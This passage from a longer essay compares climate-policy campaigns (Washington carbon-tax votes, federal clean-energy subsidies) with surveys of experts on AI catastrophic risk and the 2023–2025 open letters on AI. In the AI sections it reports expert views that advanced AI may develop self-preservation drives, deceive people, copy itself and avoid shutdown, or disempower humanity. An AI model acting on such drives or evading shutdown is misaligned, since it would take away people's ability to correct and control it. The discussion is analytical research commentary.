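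Much of the environmental movement refused to back the measure. High Country News reported before the vote that the state Democratic Party and the Washington Environmental Council opposed it, and that the activist group 350 Seattle had endorsed it and then changed its mind. Common Dreams (2016) listed the writer Naomi Klein and the Washington State Labor Council among those who did not support it. The Sierra Club (2016) adopted a position of "Do Not Support", which it distinguished from opposing the measure.

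The Sierra Club feared that the measure would reduce the state revenue needed for schools and social services. A state forecast put the loss at about $200 million a year, and the Sightline Institute, an environmental think tank, put it at nearly $80 million. Many groups wanted to spend the revenue on clean energy and green jobs instead of returning it, and believed that voters would prefer this too. They also complained that Bauman's group had not properly consulted poor and minority communities when it designed the tax.

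None of these objections is about the size of the danger, and people on both sides appealed to its urgency. Gail Gatton of Audubon Washington, a bird conservation group that backed the measure, told Fortune (2016), "We don't have time to wait." The Sierra Club also cited the urgency, but only to stress that it had not reached its decision lightly. Ellicott Dandy of OneAmerica, an immigrant advocacy group, thought it worth waiting for something better.

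Two years later, the groups that had wanted something better wrote Initiative 1631 through the Alliance for Jobs and Clean Energy, a coalition of environmental, labour and social justice groups. They called its charge a "fee" and proposed spending the revenue on green projects.

| | Initiative 732 (2016) | Initiative 1631 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Price per ton of carbon dioxide | $15, then $25 after six months, rising 3.5% a year to $100 | $15 from 2020, rising $2 a year until the state met its emissions goals |
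| Use of revenue | Tax cuts and rebates | 70% for clean air and energy, 25% for water and forests, 5% for communities |
| Supporters' spending | $3.2 million | $16.4 million |
| Opponents' spending | $1.4 million | $31.6 million |
| Vote in favour | 40.75% | 43.44% |

The oil company BP alone spent $13 million against the 2018 measure. According to Crosscut's *Washington voters reject carbon fees for second time* (2018), the opposing campaign portrayed the measure as too expensive for consumers and small businesses, unfair, and unlikely to achieve much. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues later found that nearly the same three perceptions matter most. Other critics thought a carbon tax was good policy but the initiative's design was flawed, and Kaufman responded to them in *A Carbon Tax Under Real-World Constraints* (2018).

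Even with the environmental groups' support, the 2016 measure might have failed. It fell more than 9 points short of a majority, and in 2018 a carbon price backed by the Alliance did less than 3 points better. But opponents spent over 20 times as much in 2018, so united support might have achieved more against the weaker opposition in 2016.

In *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?*, Anderson, Marinescu and Shor (2023) used votes on 12 other ballot measures to place each of about 6,000 precincts in the state on a scale from liberal to conservative. A precinct's place on this scale explained about 90% of the variation in support for the carbon taxes. The 2018 version did 3.3 points better than the 2016 version in liberal precincts and 0.7 points worse in conservative ones. Bauman's attempt to attract conservatives therefore gained very little.

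Cost also mattered. In the 2019 working paper, Anderson and colleagues estimated that the tax would have cost the average person $266 a year. Voters on average seemed to place little value on anything they would get in return, including the tax cuts in the 2016 measure. The cost helps explain why the average precinct voted no, but not why some precincts were much more hostile than others, because it was similar everywhere. We also can't tell from the votes whether people in conservative precincts doubted the danger or only disliked the tax.

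National surveys had found much more support. In 2018, 68% of Americans said they supported making fossil-fuel companies pay a carbon tax. Just before Washington voted on its 2018 measure, Anderson and colleagues surveyed people in every state about it online. Support among Washington residents was 20 percentage points lower than among people elsewhere with similar politics and backgrounds. The researchers found no such gap on 11 other environmental policies, so they attribute the gap on the measure to the campaigns in Washington.

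The 20-point figure is imprecise. If the sample matched the country's population, only about 90 of the 3,760 people who answered the question lived in Washington. But even a somewhat smaller effect would cancel the 15 points that the policies video gained in Germany. An explanation that persuades people in a survey may not persuade them during a campaign, when opponents describe the same policy less favorably.

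After voters had twice rejected carbon pricing, Washington's legislature adopted it in 2021. The law caps emissions and makes large polluters buy permits, as Pailthorp (2024) recounts in *Voters upheld Washington's major climate law*. Opponents called it a "hidden gas tax" and put its repeal on the ballot in 2024, but nearly 62% of voters rejected the repeal, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). Voters may have come to value the programmes that the permits paid for, or they may have been reluctant to overturn an existing law.

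### Subsidies instead of a tax

Congress tried to avoid resistance to carbon taxes by paying people to use cleaner technology. The Inflation Reduction Act, which became law in August 2022, offered buyers of electric cars up to $7,500 in tax credits and gave companies credits for producing clean electricity and for making equipment such as batteries and solar panels. This approach fit public opinion. In Dechezleprêtre and colleagues' survey, 59% of Americans supported subsidies for low-carbon technologies, while only 34% supported a carbon tax with equal cash payments.

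Every Republican in Congress nevertheless voted against the act. It passed because the Democrats voted together, including Senator Joe Manchin of coal-producing West Virginia. The subsidies were acceptable enough to unite them, and most of them already agreed about the problem.

Supporters hoped that Republicans would defend the subsidies once factories opened in their districts. In August 2024, 18 House Republicans did ask the Speaker not to repeal the energy credits prematurely. But in July 2025 Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which ended or shortened many of them, and only two House Republicans voted against it.

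The 2025 law ended the credits for electric cars that September and those for rooftop solar panels and heat pumps at the end of the year. New wind and solar farms could qualify only if construction began by July 4, 2026, or if they were running by the end of 2027. Congress kept the credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy and large batteries into the 2030s but added limits on Chinese involvement. It also kept the credit for capturing carbon dioxide and extended the one for cleaner fuels. Congress postponed the Inflation Reduction Act's one direct charge on pollution, a fee on methane from oil and gas operations, until 2034.

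Nuclear plants and solar farms both produce electricity without burning fossil fuels, but Congress treated them very differently. Beliefs about the danger of climate change cannot explain that difference. Republicans had long supported nuclear power more than solar, and many considered solar unreliable, so their views of each technology probably mattered more.

Subsidies are also vulnerable because they cost the government money, and a Congress that wants to pay for tax cuts can save by ending them. A carbon price raises money, so repealing Washington State's would have left the state with less to spend. The state's voters kept their carbon price eight months before Congress cut the federal subsidies, but those voters are considerably more liberal than the country as a whole.

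## What AI experts agree on and where they split

Consensus messages about climate change reported a real agreement among experts. People who want the public to accept the dangers of AI before arguing over remedies would like to cite a similar agreement, but surveys of AI experts offer much weaker evidence of one. The answers depend a good deal on how the questions are worded and which experts reply.

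### AI researchers in 2023

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey. The group contacted everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, and 2,778 people, about 15%, replied.

The researchers divided a total probability of 100% among possible outcomes for humanity, assuming that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median estimate for an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

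Small differences between such numbers mean little. Grace and colleagues also asked each researcher one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. The median estimate of the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power for humanity, was 5%. Among researchers asked about the chance that an inability to control AI would cause that outcome, the median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the second figure should not be higher than the first.

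In the same survey, about 70% of researchers thought society should give AI safety research more priority than it did. They divided almost evenly over the speed of AI development: 35% thought slower progress would be best for humanity's future, 38% thought faster progress would be, and 27% preferred the current speed. Respondents were told to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so they had no reason to reject a slowdown on the grounds that rivals would carry on.

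These answers are now three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but *FAQ* (Grace, 2025) still described its results as "coming soon" at the end of October 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. According to its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months.

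### Familiarity with safety research

Some experts may be unconcerned about AI risk because they have never studied the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this idea on 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about 10% of those Field emailed. Most were academics, and roughly one in ten worked on AI safety.

The experts' opinions formed two clusters. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own, that we could always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks were overstated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The two groups disagree about how a catastrophe could happen at all, as well as how likely it is.

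Even so, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two are compatible, because a risk can deserve concern and still be smaller than the people warning of it believe.

Many respondents did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. Some 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the tendency of intelligent agents with very different goals to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation. Respondents who knew less about such ideas also tended to worry less. Among those who knew a fair amount about "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems more capable than their human supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a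 badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of everyone else.

Field concluded that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

A handful of people may have produced much of even that correlation. The average scores Field gives for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from seven people. These seven rejected the claim that risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 on a five-point scale, while the academics averaged 3.27. Given their jobs, it would be unsurprising if they also knew the term better than everyone else by one and a half standard deviations. In a sample of this size, that difference alone would produce a correlation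 of about −0.16, even if familiarity made no difference among the other respondents.

It is also unclear whether learning about AI's dangers causes worry or results from it. People who already worry about AI have a reason to read about its dangers, and some make a career of it. Grace noticed the same eagerness when running the AI Impacts survey, as a few people wrote in to check that colleagues interested in safety had received an invitation.

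To test whether ignorance causes scepticism, Field gave each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that avoided the subject of catastrophe. Opinions barely changed whichever text people read. This is only weak evidence that ignorance isn't the cause, because just 87 people got far enough to give their views afterwards, or about 22 per text, and a few minutes of reading doesn't make someone knowledgeable about a field.

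In the larger AI Impacts survey, researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates of the danger, as Field would expect. But those who said they had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines still gave a median 5% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as the sample as a whole.

### Eight weeks of argument

A better test is to make sure people who doubt the danger know the arguments, then see whether they change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports such a test. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, making forecasts and debating online and on video calls. The institute found the worried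 participants, all specialists, through the effective altruism movement and Open Philanthropy, its funder. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists.

At the start, the median worried participant estimated a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic estimated a 0.10% chance. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the discussions.

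The median sceptic put in 80 hours, compared with 31 for the median worried participant, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Field's explanation, that unconcerned researchers have not done the reading, therefore does not fit the sceptics here. However, the institute had chosen people who disagreed strongly, and a typical unconcerned researcher might be easier to persuade.

These two groups were much further apart than Ann and Cat in the first section's example. In that example, the mild remedy was worth having if the chance of harm was above 1.2%, and the sceptics' final estimate was a tenth of that. But the example used a loss of 100, and someone might reasonably treat an existential catastrophe as ten times worse. The mild remedy would then break even at 0.12%, which matches the sceptics' estimate. Many of the sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high.

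The sceptics and the worried group agreed about more than a reader would expect from their headline numbers. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, and the worried group saw a 40% chance. Severe harm included extinction, a major fall in population, or very low well-being.

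They disagreed far more about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing every human would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond to the danger.

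Some disagreement about the chance of catastrophe is really disagreement about remedies. Two people who agree completely about the technology will give different estimates if one expects governments to step in after the first serious accidents and the other expects them to do nothing. The first person's estimate will be lower, but it would be a mistake to quote it as a reason not to regulate, because it depends on governments regulating.

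The participants looked for events before 2030 that might narrow the disagreement, but they expected the answer to one of their best questions to close only about 5% of the gap. Evidence that would persuade one group would often not persuade the other. The sceptics wanted to see real demonstrations of dangerous abilities, such as an AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown, and gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. The questions that mattered most to the worried group were about progress in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

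### What counts as a catastrophe

The most detailed recent survey produced much more alarming numbers, partly because it covered much more than extinction. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method. The experts answered anonymously in September 2025. In October and November, they saw a summary of everyone's ratings and reasons and could revise their own. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds.

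The study covered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination and fraud to AI systems pursuing their own goals. For each risk in their own areas of expertise, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or the worldwide collapse of democracy. Assuming organisations and governments carried on as they were, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance, on average, of causing catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for dangerous capabilities, such as an AI's ability to deceive people or help design weapons.

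Saeri and colleagues caution against reading the results as a high chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. If the 18 risks were independent, a 10% chance for each would mean an 85% chance of at least one, but many of them overlap.

The definition also treats a million deaths, which would be one of the worst disasters in modern history, as equal to a $100 billion loss, which could come from several years of cybercrime without killing anyone. An expert who gives a 15% chance of catastrophe in this sense doesn't necessarily believe that AI threatens human survival.

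Recruitment probably raised the numbers too. The researchers emailed experts in their own database and asked participants to suggest colleagues, which produced 163 responses from 826 invitations. They also recruited through professional networks and a public form where experts could nominate themselves, and up to 109 of the 272 participants came this way. All participants had to have relevant experience or publications, but Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer to rate AI risks are likely to be more concerned than those who do not. Experts may also be especially worried about the areas they chose to work in.

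The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) shows how much estimates of AI risk depend on the definition of harm. In May and June 2026, the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. For a catastrophe directly caused by AI that killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the median expert gave a 1% chance by 2050 if AI progressed slowly and 5% if it progressed rapidly.

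| Who answered | Harm caused by AI | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues' AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe loss of human power | Within 100 years | 5% |
| Worried group in the adversarial collaboration, 2023 | Existential catastrophe | By 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, 2023 | Existential catastrophe | By 2100 | 0.12% |
| Saeri and colleagues' experts, 2025 | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar, from dangerous capabilities alone | By 2030 | 21.5% |
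| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | Over a tenth of humanity killed | By 2050 | 1% (slow progress) to 5% (rapid) |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | 62% |

All of these figures are medians except Saeri and colleagues', which is a mean. A few very high estimates can pull a mean well above the median. For example, when Grace and colleagues asked about extinction within 100 years, the mean estimate was 14% and the median was 5%.

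The superforecasters on the 2026 panel thought a smaller disaster slightly more likely than the experts did, so skilled forecasters are not sceptical of every danger from AI. The sharpest dispute is over whether such disasters could grow into a threat to humanity as a whole. Some panel members expected early accidents to lead to protective rules before that happened.

### The same experts on danger and policy

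Researchers have to ask the same people about both danger and policy to find out how closely views on the two are related. Few have done so, and none of the studies here does it thoroughly for loss of control.

Saeri and colleagues came close by also asking their experts to estimate the risks in a world where organisations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce them. The average chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to about 12%. This makes e, as defined in the first section, about 0.44, almost as high as Ann's estimate for the costly remedy. But the researchers deliberately left these efforts vague, so one expert might have imagined voluntary testing and another a system of licences. Even with these efforts, the estimated chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% for five risks.

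The experts also rated how responsible different groups were for dealing with each risk. For most risks they gave the highest ratings to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the wider public the most vulnerable but gave them much less responsibility. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost.

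Field asked people when we should build artificial general intelligence, defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Those who answered "soon" tended to agree that we can always turn AI systems off, and those who answered "never" firmly disagreed. People who trust that we can turn AI off may see less reason to wait. It may also be that people who want the technology soon prefer to believe we can turn it off, which would be a form of solution aversion, but we can't distinguish between these explanations with a single survey.

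*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports what AI researchers think about systems that might have feelings or other experiences of their own. The researchers supported developers introducing safeguards now (an average of 0.79 on a scale from −2 to 2). They opposed a government ban (−0.91) and opposed doing nothing even more strongly (−1.17). But they were divided on whether governments should pass regulation now (−0.09), even though they leaned slightly towards the view that such systems would be more dangerous to humanity (0.29). The public's average on regulation was 0.81.

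*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful design, although it covers the economy instead of catastrophe. Its respondents were economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the American public. They forecast the pace of AI progress and its effects on growth and employment, predicted what six policies would achieve, and said which of those policies they supported.

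The median member of every group expected substantial AI progress by 2030 and economic growth of 2.5% a year, but the groups differed much more on policy. Among economists, 72% supported retraining workers for an economy with AI, but only 37% supported a universal basic income and 14% a job guarantee. The public favoured both the targeted measures and the broad ones. Two groups can therefore make similar forecasts and still want different remedies. Forecasts may still influence policy views, since similar medians can conceal large differences within a group.

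### Why AI has no equivalent of the 97%

Climate scientists can accept or reject the statement behind the 97% figure, but AI experts mostly give probabilities, so anyone calculating the share who agree has to decide how high a probability counts as agreement. In the 2023 survey, 58% of researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, 38% gave them at least 10%, and about 10% gave them at least 25%. A campaigner could use any of these as the share of experts who think AI could be disastrous.

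*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, refers to a "broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat of catastrophe, and mentions the 38% figure soon afterwards. But that figure means 62% of the researchers put the chance below 10%. The question also covered bad outcomes of any kind, not just those caused by misaligned AI.

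It is also unclear who counts as an expert on AI risk. Climate scientists study the climate, but most AI researchers study how to make AI work, and many know little about its dangers. Safety researchers know more, but many chose the job because they were already worried. Superforecasters have the best record of prediction, but neither they nor anyone else has been tested on predicting human extinction.

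A single probability may not be a good way to express what an expert thinks. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. People who are asked how confident they are that a star will come up might reasonably answer one in six, because they know of only one star. If they are asked whether a star could come up, they might answer four in six, based on the same knowledge. AI experts are in a similar position. Most of their uncertainty comes from not knowing how the technology will develop, so two experts who know the same things may give very different numbers.

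AI experts also have different dangers in mind. When Saeri and colleagues asked experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was picked by only 27%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the criticism that attention to extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, including discrimination and loss of privacy. These critics may want strict regulation of AI, but for different reasons than safety researchers.

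Most experts accept that AI could cause serious harm and that it is worth working to prevent it. They disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are, when they might come and how they would happen. The 70% who wanted more priority for safety research are probably the closest thing to a consensus that a campaigner could report, and they agreed about a remedy. But that remedy requires little sacrifice from AI researchers and might fund some of them, so their support for it is weak evidence that they would accept a law that slowed their own work.

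## Open letters on AI: one named a risk, two asked for a halt

People who sign an open letter publicly endorse its text, whereas experts usually answer surveys anonymously. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, proposed a remedy in each of the open letters on AI it organised in March 2023 and October 2025. The Center for AI Safety left remedies out of the one-sentence statement it organised in May 2023.

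### The call for a six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose one if the laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to agree on safety rules. The signatories also asked for new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI, and watermarks to identify AI-generated material.

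Kahn (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people signed in the first days, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed too, as did the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of three leading laboratories, did not sign.

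Altman told an audience at MIT in April that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He also said that OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4. A month later, he told a Senate hearing that the company had no plans to start within six months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). OpenAI therefore expected to do roughly what the signatories wanted, at least with its next major model, but Altman did not sign. Signing would have turned the plan into a public promise, which is harder to drop and might have set a precedent for longer pauses.

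Hassabis thought a six-month moratorium would not help, because only the people who signed would stop and nobody could monitor everyone else, including China. He also feared that a long moratorium would make matters worse, because chips and data centres would keep improving and many more people would be able to build dangerous systems by the end.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio for work on neural networks, left Google that spring to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Daniel (2023), in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*, reports that Hinton considered AI an existential risk, possibly more urgent than climate change. He thought climate change had an obvious solution ("just stop burning carbon"), but said that with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do". He called a pause "utterly unrealistic" and said that if the United States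 stopped, "China wouldn't". In the first section's terms, his p was high, but his e for a pause was close to zero. He wanted development to continue, with comparable resources going into safety.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, refused to sign for the opposite reason. He wanted governments to shut down frontier development altogether. So the lack of a signature is poor evidence of how dangerous someone thinks AI is.

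The institute answered some of these objections in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It argued that very few companies could train such large models, and that a pause could apply above a set amount of training computation, which is a reasonable measure of how powerful a model will be. It also argued that other countries could not catch up in six months. It suspected that the laboratories would like to pause but felt they had to keep up with competitors, a pressure that a joint commitment would relieve. As a precedent, it cited the biologists who halted experiments on recombinant DNA before agreeing on safety rules at a conference in 1975.

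The answer about catching up is convincing, and six months is also too short for chips to improve as much as Hassabis feared. But the institute conceded that the governance measures it wanted would take longer than six months, and a pause long enough to build the new institutions would have brought the objections back.

No laboratory paused because of the letter. Six months later, Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads the institute, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected any to pause, and blamed a "race to the bottom" between companies. Hinton had called a pause unrealistic for a similar reason, but Tegmark took the race as a reason to ask for one.

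### Critics who rejected the diagnosis

The first footnote of the March letter cites a 2021 paper by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the dangers of large language models, usually known as "Stochastic Parrots". All four objected to the letter within days. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes their reply at length. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, and had proposed watermarking in 2021, but they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" about imaginary "powerful digital minds" overshadowed these proposals.

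They wanted people to worry about what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, published their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, which asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. These four supported some of the other remedies although they rejected the danger, unlike Hinton, who accepted it but rejected the pause.

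The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made a similar criticism, according to Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023). They argued that the signatories proposed nothing to reduce the harms of existing AI, such as misinformation, the unpaid use of artists' work and leaks of personal data. This is overstated, because the signatories also proposed watermarks and legal liability, which would address some of those harms. But the criticism is fair when applied to the pause itself, which would have left every existing system in use.

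Tegmark replied that citing people means only that they endorse the sentence in question, not the whole letter. The institute called present harms "deeply concerning" and said it was possible to deal with both them and future dangers. The two concerns are compatible, but legislators and journalists have limited time, and talk of extinction may still leave less of it for discrimination or labour conditions.

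Some critics also questioned the organisers' motives. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). The Musk Foundation was a major donor, and others suspected Musk of trying to slow competitors. Tegmark said Musk had no part in drafting the letter.

### Twenty-two words without a remedy

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published two months later, is one sentence long. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other risks on that scale.

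*A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the letter that named AI a risk. They included Hinton, as well as Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, the three laboratory heads who had not signed the March letter. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, also signed, though he is not among the prominent signatories listed on the March letter. Bengio, Russell and Mostaque signed both.

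Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta, had not signed the statement when it was released. The Center for AI Safety noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that no leaders from Meta had signed. Meyer (2023) pointed out in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* that Musk and Wozniak were also missing, although both had supported a much more demanding text in March.

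Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that he deliberately left out remedies because "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would dilute the message. A single sentence could unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks or how to prevent them. He also wanted to correct the belief that only "a handful of doomers" were worried, when many people in the field expressed concern in private.

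This second aim explains how a statement can be useful without demanding anything. A worried researcher may keep quiet for fear of looking eccentric. Once hundreds of respected colleagues have signed, the researcher knows that others are worried and that everyone else knows it too. Hassabis has said he signed because credible people needed to contradict the idea that there was no risk at all, though he would have liked the statement to include a sentence about the benefits of AI. The environmentalist Bill McKibben told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped people might deal with one of these problems in time.

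Meyer was less impressed. He thought the lack of detail had attracted the laboratory leaders, since the sentence made their technology sound powerful without "any concrete actions" that might limit their options. Hendrycks hoped the statement would prompt more thought about policy. Altman had already told senators that month that AI needed regulation, and he supported government licences for the makers of the largest models, but signing the statement did not commit him or anyone else to that remedy.

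The statement also did not satisfy people who rejected the claim that AI threatens human existence. Bender wrote on Twitter that people should worry about the real harms done by corporations, not about "Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. In Scientific American, Hanna and Bender argued that policy should focus on not using the technology to hurt people, and gave the policing of Black and Indigenous families as an example. Hendrycks responded to such criticism by asking governments and the industry to address immediate risks and the threat to human existence together.

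The sentence proposes no remedy, and it also leaves out most of what people would need to agree on about the risk itself. It includes no estimate of how likely extinction is or when it might happen. People who put the chance at 1% and at 50% can both sign it and still disagree about almost everything else. So it is hard to know how many of the extra signatures came from dropping the call for a pause and how many came from avoiding numbers and dates.

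### A prohibition with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build superintelligence "safely and controllably", and until the public strongly supported building it. The statement was nearly as short as the May 2023 statement, but it proposed a much stronger remedy than the March letter.

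The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported that more than 1,000 experts and public figures supported the call for a prohibition on superintelligence at first. The institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), lists religious leaders, five Nobel laureates and people from opposite ends of American politics, such as Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* calls the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

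| | March 2023 | May 2023 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remedy | Six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 | None | Prohibition on superintelligence until two conditions are met |
| Early signatures | More than 1,100 | More than 350 | More than 1,000 |
| Bengio | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Hinton | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| Wozniak | Signed | Not on the list at release | Signed |
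| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Did not sign | All signed | Not among the notable signatories announced |

The signature totals are a poor measure of support. Members of the public could sign both of the Future of Life Institute's letters online, and the institute has since counted 31,810 signatures for the pause and 134,015 for the prohibition. The Center for AI Safety confirmed each signatory by email or in person.

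Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, criticised the October statement for its vagueness. Zvi Mowshowitz describes the ensuing argument in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Ball thought any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". As Mowshowitz understood him, Ball believed that stopping everyone from building superintelligence would require a global organisation with almost unchecked power, which he considered worse than the danger.

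The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can first establish that they share a goal and then work out how to reach it. Tegmark compared the statement to early demands for a ban on child labour, which reformers made before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are much easier to implement. He has a point. A country that bans child labour protects its own children whatever its neighbours do, but a national ban on superintelligence would protect nobody if another country built it.

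Ball also said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had opposed superintelligence forever. The condition about safety worried him because he could not see how research would continue under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, because he assumed the drafters had included the condition as a concession to people like Ball.

The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Russell said it only required adequate safety measures and was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it a "short, unequivocal call for a global ban". Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have written a different statement but signed anyway to avoid a quarrel over small differences.

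Hinton's signature is perhaps the most interesting, because in 2023 he dismissed a much milder pause as unrealistic. He may have become more hopeful about enforcement, or more frightened. A prohibition on something nobody has built yet, with no start date and no enforcer, is also easier to support than a pause meant to begin immediately.

### How other people answered the May sentence

Researchers have since asked several groups whether they agree with the May 2023 sentence. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people at a Harvard book talk and compared their answers with those from two earlier surveys.

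| Who answered | When | Number of people | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US voters, in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute | July 2023 | 1,001 | 70% |
| Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | 273 | About 40% |
| Audience at the Harvard event, before it began | March 2026 | 89 | 93% |
| The same audience afterwards | March 2026 | 89 | 96% |

The speaker was Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes, spent 35 minutes in conversation with Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who put counterarguments to him, and then took questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey before and after the event.

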